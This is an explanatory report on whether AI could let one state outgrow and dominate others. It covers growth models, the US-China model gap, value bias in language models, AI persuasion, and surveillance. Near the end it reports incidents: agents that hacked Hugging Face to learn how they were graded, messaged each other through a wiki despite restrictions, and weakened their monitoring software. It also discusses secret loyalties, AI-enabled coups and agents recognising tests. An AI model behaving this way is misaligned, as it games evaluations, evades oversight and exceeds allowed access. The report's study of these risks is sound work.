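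The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and send business to Chinese competitors.

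A bloc that succeeded might then split. If 51 people out of 100 could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to form the bloc at all. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply is convincing for a single country but does not apply to an alliance, and America's recent withdrawals from international bodies give its allies reason to worry about a split.

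He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only by making a large, deliberate effort to block the spread of its technology. He thinks an American-led bloc might do this to authoritarian countries by extending existing chip controls, or a small group might do it after seizing power in a coup. A temporary lead could then become permanent if the leader took most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

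A single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, but Davidson thinks it is unlikely to outgrow everyone else. A company that started with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns.

### The comparison with industrial Britain

Davidson argues that the United States could produce more than half of world output, citing the eightfold growth in Britain's share during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also grew eightfold, it would reach 8 to 3, or about 73 percent of the world total.

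Britain's eightfold rise, from about 1 percent to 8 percent of world output, took from 1500 to 1900, and industrialisation began only in the second half of the eighteenth century. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at 2.9 percent in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. On those figures, the ratio of British output to everyone else's grew about 3.3 times, and the same increase would take the United States to only 52 percent. Maddison also adjusted for price differences between countries, and with that adjustment the American share today is about 15 percent and would rise to 37 percent. AI could have a much bigger effect than steam, but the British case does not show that it will.

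Britain also tried to stop other countries from copying its machines by barring skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and by the end of 1790 was spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island. Britain's share of world output slipped to about 8 percent by 1913, when the American share was about 19 percent. An AI company can keep a model on its own computers, and Britain had no similar way to contain what its craftsmen knew, but a thief can copy a stolen model perfectly and quickly.

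### When a head start lasts

A model published by the research organisation RAND treats the spread of technology as a force that might or might not be strong enough. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leading and a trailing bloc with a gap *x* in the quality of their AI and a gap *z* in how widely their economies use it. In the simplest version, with plenty of hardware and fast investment, the gaps change like this once the initial head start is over:

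change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms are negative if the follower tends to catch up. A value of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap in about five years. β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, such as by generating data to learn from, and ρ measures how strongly better AI increases use. When both λ terms are negative, the gaps keep widening if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

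In an example where AI progress stalls, both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The gaps close because βρ is 0.005, far below the product of the λ terms, 0.0625. In another example, both λ terms are −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9. βρ is then 0.81, far above the λ product of 0.04, so the gaps grow even though the follower is good at copying. In this version, the gaps always grow if λₓ is positive because better AI speeds up work on the next AI.

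Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the full model, which adds hardware and income, picking values at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years, and 96 percent of those cases involved self-improving AI.

Sytsma makes clear that these shares are not probabilities. He picked values of λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed self-improving AI from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the rest. The model mostly shows how much the gap depends on whether AI can speed up its own improvement.

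It also suggests that waiting hurts the follower, because restrictions on the leader usually worked better when they began earlier. Sytsma tested a package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supplies and construction that began once the leader was five times richer than the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 6 percent of those with it.

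The model leaves out wars, third countries and trade in goods. It assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and will stay under human control. It also assumes that copying does not get faster as the gap grows, although countries that are far behind have more to copy. Sytsma notes that faster catch-up across large gaps could turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap.

### Economists' forecasts

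Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate as much as Davidson's argument requires. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, examines whether AI could repeat what happened when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Among the estimates it collects, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by a total of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, while Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues expect 20 to 45 percent.

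Acemoglu's estimate is low because he multiplies several modest numbers. He assumed in 2024 that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and that companies would find it worth using for about 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Savings of about 14 percent on each would raise productivity by less than 0.7 percent, and extra investment accounts for the rest of his estimate. AI has improved a lot since then, so his numbers now look cautious.

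Even the highest of these estimates adds less than 4 percentage points a year to growth. The Council of Economic Advisers also cites a much older paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles in just under two years, which is about the speed Davidson's argument needs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will replace nearly all human work or only some of it. The White House paper leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its estimates are not evidence for or against Davidson's argument.

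The paper also argues that AI investment added 1.3 percent, at an annual rate, to American output in the first half of 2025, and that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. The argument is weak because building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

### Military power

Davidson leaves war out of his argument, but a country that expected to become economically irrelevant might attack or sabotage the leader while it still could. Nuclear weapons also limit what wealth can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

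A leading state could remove a rival's threat of nuclear retaliation only by finding nearly all of the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by shooting down nearly all of its missiles. AI might help with both, but it could also help the rival hide its forces. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) describe four military contests that AI could change: hiding against finding, quantity against quality, central against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They suggest that American forces might have to change how they operate to benefit fully from AI, so better technology may not bring a military advantage straight away.

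The belief that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead could itself cause a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that this belief is driving a dangerous race. They recommend making AI systems more resilient so that countries have less to fear from briefly falling behind.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, the distance between them is a rough guide to the distance between the two countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. The research group Epoch AI has made similar comparisons, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at hacking and related tasks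 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Comparison | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model, general ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open model, general ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
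| Open models, cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Some of these figures may make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they have released.

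Rivals whose AI models are months behind can still threaten the leading state. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

The United States leads by much more in computing power than in AI models. It had about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, although the Council of Economic Advisers notes that the data behind this estimate covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total. American companies also invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion of private investment in China, but the Chinese government was expected to spend about $56 billion in 2025. So far, having several times as much computing power has put American models only months ahead. But the extra computing power also lets American companies run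 far more copies of their models, which would matter more if AI did most of the work in an economy.

There was an early test in autumn 2026 of whether a leader can block copying. American security agencies and AI companies had stepped up their efforts against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for the leading model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, said that the gap between the best open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot released the model's weights. The Chinese columnist She Zongming reported this projection in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) and took the new model as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation.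 This evidence is limited, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved.

### From a gap of months to a larger one

A three-month lead could become much more valuable if AI research speeds up. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in January 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes much of the code at the leading companies, though people still direct the research.

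Better software has recently had about the same effect as doubling the available computing power every six months. Sytsma uses estimates by Daniel Eth and Davidson that fully automated research might make this progress three to six times faster, cutting the doubling time to one or two months. At the recent pace, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times a rival's computing power, but with a doubling every month it would be equivalent to having eight times a rival's computing power.

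This calculation assumes that the follower stays three months behind, but automated researchers could also help followers copy faster, which would shorten the delay. Companies with many users, however, might pull further ahead. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that closed models could gain an advantage by learning directly from users' feedback, which resembles the link between use and quality in RAND's model.

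The present gap also reflects the leaders' decision to sell their models, which lets rivals use them, study them and see what is possible. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop selling its best models abroad, and the gap could then grow in a way no one can predict from today's figures. But this would be expensive, since only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States, and foreign customers help pay for the next generation of chips and models.

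## Do language models spread the language and values of the countries that build them?

A language model is an AI system that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Both American and Chinese models tend to answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. People who accept a model's suggestions as they type end up writing more alike, and a model instructed to change someone's mind about a policy often succeeds to some extent. These findings don't prove that AI spreads its makers' values, as commentators sometimes claim, because a model can have a cultural bias without changing how its users write, and users can accept a suggested phrase without changing their convictions. There is good evidence of cultural bias and some evidence of changed writing, but hardly any on how years of everyday use affect people's beliefs.

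### Where a tilt could enter

Developers first train a model on text, much of it from the web. About half of the text on the internet is in English, according to an estimate cited in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), although fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak it. What English speakers write about family, religion or politics therefore has a disproportionate influence on the model.

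In post-training, developers then adjust how the model behaves. People compare its answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so its answers depend partly on who these people are and what instructions they get. Some developers also write principles for their models. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

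Governments can add their own demands. Since 2023 China has required its companies' models to embody socialist values. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order covered only government purchases, but a company may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

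### Performance in smaller languages

Models still work best in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested seven AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, in English and ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English, where the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower. The gap was no smaller for larger models, and weaknesses in the models explained about 55 percent of it.

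Translation is improving faster. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average scores rose across successive models from 0.33 to 0.51 in languages with little digital text, and from 0.82 to 0.85 in languages with a lot. The best recent models score about 0.74 in languages with little text. The gap was bound to narrow somewhat, because scores in the other languages had little room to rise, but going from 0.33 to 0.74 is a large improvement.

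Few models do this well, though. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a series of languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 with widely used languages and 79.4 with smaller ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing for agents, because the test compared larger and smaller models rather than older and newer ones. While the gap lasts, people who know English get more out of the same agent, which gives others one more reason to learn English.

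### Placing a model on a map of values

Researchers compare language models with people by giving the models survey questions that people in many countries have already answered. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which they later updated to include GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and respect for authority. The surveys covered 107 countries and territories.

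A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces each country's ten average answers to two scores that preserve as much of the difference between countries as possible. One score runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The two scores place each country on a map. Tao and colleagues told five GPT models to answer as "an average human being", varied the wording for all but the oldest, and put the models' average answers on the same map.

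GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries more than any others.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test with twelve models. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese models, were in the self-expression half. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), about 0.45 units from the earlier study's reference point of (3.35, 0.50). That is a small distance on a map where Finland and Jordan are about four units apart.

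A model's exact position means much less. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units. To measure this kind of noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*r* + *w*) / *m*

for each model and question. Here *r* is how much the model's answers vary when researchers simply ask again, *w* is how much they vary with the wording, and *m* is how much average answers vary from one model to another. If *r* is 0.3, *w* is 0.9 and *m* is 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is bigger than the differences the test is supposed to detect. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality was justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer.

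This is a good reason to ignore claims that one model is slightly more Western than another. It is a weaker objection to the broad finding, because the ratio measures whether the test can distinguish models from each other, not from people in Jordan. The friendly and combative tones also pushed models further towards self-expression on average. But all the questions were in English, which may have encouraged Western answers.

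### American and Chinese models

Haslett and colleagues tested ten American and ten Chinese models in both English and Chinese. They used a questionnaire on moral principles such as care, loyalty and authority, and a part of the World Values Survey that asks whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. They compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people on the questionnaire and more than 5,000 on the survey. All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones.

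The researchers measured likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow exactly the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Models' survey answers were about 0.30 more similar to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. For Chinese models, this gap was only about 0.03 smaller. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference. Questions about homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment were among those that contributed most to the gap. The World Values Survey has found countries drifting apart on similar questions.

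Other comparisons partly agree. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models simulated Chinese and American opinion about as well as other models did. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values, while DeepSeek's model did not.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why Chinese models share the tilt, because the companies keep their training data secret. One likely cause is the amount of English on the web. Another is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing with its models. Training models to avoid harm, a common practice, may also contribute, because the Americans in the questionnaire study rated care for others much higher than the Chinese participants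 did. If these explanations are right, Chinese companies took on American norms along with American text and training methods, without any pressure from the US government.

### State media and national loyalties

Models differ more on questions about governments and politicians. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models described political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models' moral judgements varied with the region they came from and the language of the question.

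State-controlled media are one cause. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open collection of training text for wording from government-scripted news and from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

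To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's open Llama 2 model further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time.

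The pattern extends beyond China. Researchers studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably commercial models answered questions about its government in that language compared with English. This is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers repeated the test with newer models.

State media can make up a large part of the online text in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts their share of web text in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China, at 17.8 percent. A developer who adds web text to improve a model's Uyghur will also add government text, unless someone removes it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model filter out Russian state propaganda.

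Post-training can also make a model favour a particular country. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), Bladon and Bent compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's stray military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China, although most of its training text was Chinese. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

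The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. With only seven models, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China. The results may also understate the effect of training text, because a model can have tendencies that forced choices do not reveal before post-training.

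A model does not necessarily side with the government of the country that built it. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions and asked them to support, oppose or abstain on each one. Chupilkin then used a standard method for placing countries on a scale by their votes to measure each model's distance from the five permanent members of the Security Council.

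| Model | Resolutions supported | Supported when the US voted no and China and Russia voted yes | Closest permanent member, 2001–25 (distance) | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

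GPT-5 supported nearly every resolution, so this result does not make it pro-Russian. It may have done so because most resolutions state principles that are hard to object to. In 2020, for example, the Assembly approved a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, but all four models supported it. Diplomats also consider legal and strategic consequences, which a model given only the text may miss. American models' answers can therefore resemble the American public's views on family and sex but differ from the American government's votes at the United Nations.

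### How suggestions change writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a model's cultural bias affects its users. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave. Just over half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

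The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same subject from 0.48 to 0.54. They moved Indians' writing towards Americans' natural style more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indians', although both effects were small. When people wrote leave requests without suggestions, a simple program correctly identified the writer as Indian or American 83 percent of the time. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60 percent, not much better than guessing. Corrected grammar did not explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

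The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while one who used the suggestions wrote about family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". But the suggestions also cut the time Indians needed to write by 35 percent, which is a strong reason to keep using them.

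The experiment measured how people wrote but did not measure their values. Among the Indian participants, 3 of 24 chose Christmas as their favourite festival without AI suggestions and 5 of 36 did with them, so there is little sign that the suggestions changed this preference. Egyptian scribes once added a Roman clause to contracts whose contents stayed Greek or Egyptian, and a borrowed phrase in an email may likewise reflect little change in the writer's values. The experiment also did not test whether people kept the new style when they later wrote without AI.

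### Persuasion

A language model whose suggestions favour one view can affect users' opinions as well as their wording. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media was good for society while a model suggested text that favoured one answer. They were more likely to argue for that answer, and their replies to a later survey leaned the same way.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to persuade people of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. Among GPT-4o participants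 whom the researchers contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviours such as signing a petition.

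These experiments show that a model can change political opinions, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary use changes deep convictions. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot at length. Most of the issues were also questions of British policy, on which people may change their minds more easily than on religion or family. On the other hand, nine minutes is very short compared with years of daily use, and no experiment has yet lasted long enough to measure the effect of such use.

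Countries without the best models could also use AI for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o's. A poorer government or a protest movement could afford to do the same.

### Translation, steering and rival models

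One of the main reasons to learn English is the number of people it lets a learner talk to, which the Q-value measures. Good machine translation weakens that reason. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local job markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translator jobs and demand for workers who spoke languages such as Spanish and Chinese both grew more slowly where more people used Google Translate. They estimated in 2025 that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translator jobs.

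The study is only indirect evidence about English, since it measured American employers' demand for other languages. In India or Nigeria, employers might keep requiring English as a sign of a good education even if translation made it unnecessary for the work. Translation could also spread values without spreading English. A farmer in Bihar can now get advice in Hindi from an American model, and that advice may reflect American assumptions about family or money.

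Users can counter some of these assumptions by telling a model which society to represent. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, its answers moved closer to the survey results for 71 percent of countries and territories. The distance between its answers and Jordan's survey results fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, where the model had matched people's answers almost exactly, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

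The language of the question can also steer models significantly towards a country's opinions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research by Walker and Timoneda in which GPT models gave more conservative answers in the languages of conservative societies. But newer models are not always easier to steer. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could match either Chinese or American answers fairly well, but GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to American ones even with Chinese instructions.

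Most people probably never give a model such instructions, and an email autocomplete tool has no place to enter them. But a company or ministry that builds a service on a model can set the instructions once for all users. The service could then fit local customs better, or repeat the government's views.

Users can also switch to a rival model, which gives them a choice on questions such as whether China or the United States was right in a dispute, but much less of one on sexual morality, where American and Chinese models lean the same way. A model built for a particular culture does not always reflect that culture's values. AceGPT, an Arabic model from Saudi and Chinese developers, refused to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's question about national pride, so they could not properly place it on the map. When they filled in a neutral answer as a rough check, the model landed near countries in East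 Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

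## Would AI remove the limits that earlier dominant powers met?

Rome and Britain needed local people to govern for them, could not watch distant officials closely and had to put down revolts. Both also changed the values they promoted, and eventually lost the power to promote any. AI might weaken all of these limits, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Economists have measured how facial recognition affects unrest in China, and AI companies have published cases of their agents misbehaving. The arguments that AI could replace soldiers or make a state's values permanent concern technology that nobody has built yet.

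### Dependence on local people

Orders have no effect unless enough people carry them out. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted commandos to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was organising resistance. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could demand machines that obeyed nobody else, or a developer could give them a secret loyalty that testers missed. The paper is about small groups seizing power in their own countries, but obedient machines would help an occupying power in the same way.

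Rome had about 4.3 soldiers for every 1,000 people it ruled. At that ratio, the United States would need 34 million soldiers to control the 7.9 billion people outside its borders, and it has about 1.3 million on active duty. Places in revolt need many more. RAND analyst James Quinlivan calculated in 1995 that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, the United States would need 158 million. No country could recruit that many of its own citizens. Robots might one day make up the shortfall, but in 2024 the world's factories had only about 4.7 million industrial robots, most of them stationary arms.

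AI is much closer to replacing clerks than police officers. Britain relied on chiefs partly because they spoke the language and knew local custom. A language model can already translate a petition, check a tax return or draft a judgment, though less well in smaller languages. Drones kill many soldiers in Ukraine, but they cannot search a house, and people still build, supply and launch them.

The best argument that limits would remain is that other countries would still control their own land, factories and power stations. An AI tax office in Nairobi would need Kenyan electricity and cables, unless the dominant state ran it from abroad by satellite. Even then, the state would depend on Kenyans for anything it wanted from Kenya's farms and ports. Strikes by oil workers did much to bring down the Shah of Iran. Robots could eventually do that work too, but other countries would first have to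 let them in. Those countries would therefore have the most bargaining power while the dominant state was still building its machines abroad, and much less afterwards.

A dominant state might also avoid the problem by taking unclaimed resources elsewhere in the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the state could then dominate other countries without attacking them. Kenya's control of its power stations, for example, would give it little protection. But the first machines to extract those resources would have to come from Earth, where the state would still need suppliers.

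### Oversight of distant agents

If four officials in a chain each carried out 80 percent of the order they received, 41 percent of the original order would take effect, compared with 96 percent for four AI agents that each carried out 99 percent. A ruler could also test an AI governor in thousands of simulated crises before appointing it, and later read a record of everything it did in office, which Roman emperors could not do with the senators they appointed as governors.

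Using identical copies of an AI model as governors would change the risk of rebellion. Suppose a state has 1,000 governors, each with a 5 percent chance of turning against it. If they are people who decide separately, about 50 will rebel and the other 950 can help to stop them. If they are copies of one model, they share any hidden flaw that would cause a rebellion, so there is a 95 percent chance that none will rebel and a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 will, possibly on the same day.

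Present agents do not reliably follow instructions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them in a test. Other agents used an old wiki to message each other despite restrictions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. Anthropic has had incidents too, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses risks across the industry.

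The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so to get a good score, not to gain lasting power. Roman town councils similarly cared more about delivering the right total of tax than about whether the assessments were honest. Kapoor and Narayanan stand between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see a crisis that will worsen as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Even on a milder view, a state that gave such agents weapons would be taking a serious risk. The messages on the wiki are also a bad sign for any plan to have AI agents monitor each other.

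Outsiders also find it hard to check how far such agents can be trusted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' position partly resembled that of ministers in London who had to judge India from a viceroy's letters.

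Rome lasted for centuries with corrupt officials, so a state doesn't need perfect agents. AI could probably do the everyday work of collecting taxes and applying rules much better. It is harder to establish that AI agents would stay loyal in a rare crisis, because an agent that behaves well in a thousand tests may have recognised them as tests.

### Resistance and surveillance

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 and searched nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology the next quarter.

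Because police buy facial recognition where they have had trouble, comparing places that have a lot of it with places that have little would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether it would also break out in a particular prefecture. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. With everything in standard deviations, their basic result was

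effect of unrest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23*A*

where *A* is how far the police's past purchases were above average. One extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. When police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. Nor, as far as the researchers could tell, did facial recognition in places such as hospitals and schools, so the results probably reflect policing rather than a richer or better-run local government.

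The result is credible but not very precise, and two of the four versions just miss the usual standard for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Nobody controlled the weather, but the police chose where to buy the technology. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The Chinese police already had officers in every town, which a foreign power might not have.

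Repression also improved the technology. Two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software than they otherwise would have, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. A dominant state could therefore keep its intermediaries in power more cheaply by supplying these allied rulers with the means to suppress their own people.

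A state could use AI to monitor speech as well as faces. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers, which together made roughly one person for every 60 inhabitants. People speak about 16,000 words a day on average. In 2025, some small models already cost only 10 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). At that price, a model could read everything one person said in a year for about 80 cents. Covering everyone on Earth would cost about $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States spends on intelligence. Recording all that speech would be much harder than reading it, and people who knew about the recording would learn to leave their phones at home.

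Surveillance can stop a revolt without making anyone more content. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot whatever happens, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the police frighten the second person into waiting for two others, only the first person riots. The other 98 are as willing to riot as they were before, and a small change could set them off.

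In a survey taken a few months after the 1989 revolution and reported by the economist Timur Kuran, 76 percent of East Germans said it had been a complete surprise. The Stasi had files on millions of people, but East Germany's leaders did not order a massacre and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Surveillance also did lasting harm. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, some of which had recruited more informers than others. They found that after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other and their institutions less, and earned less.

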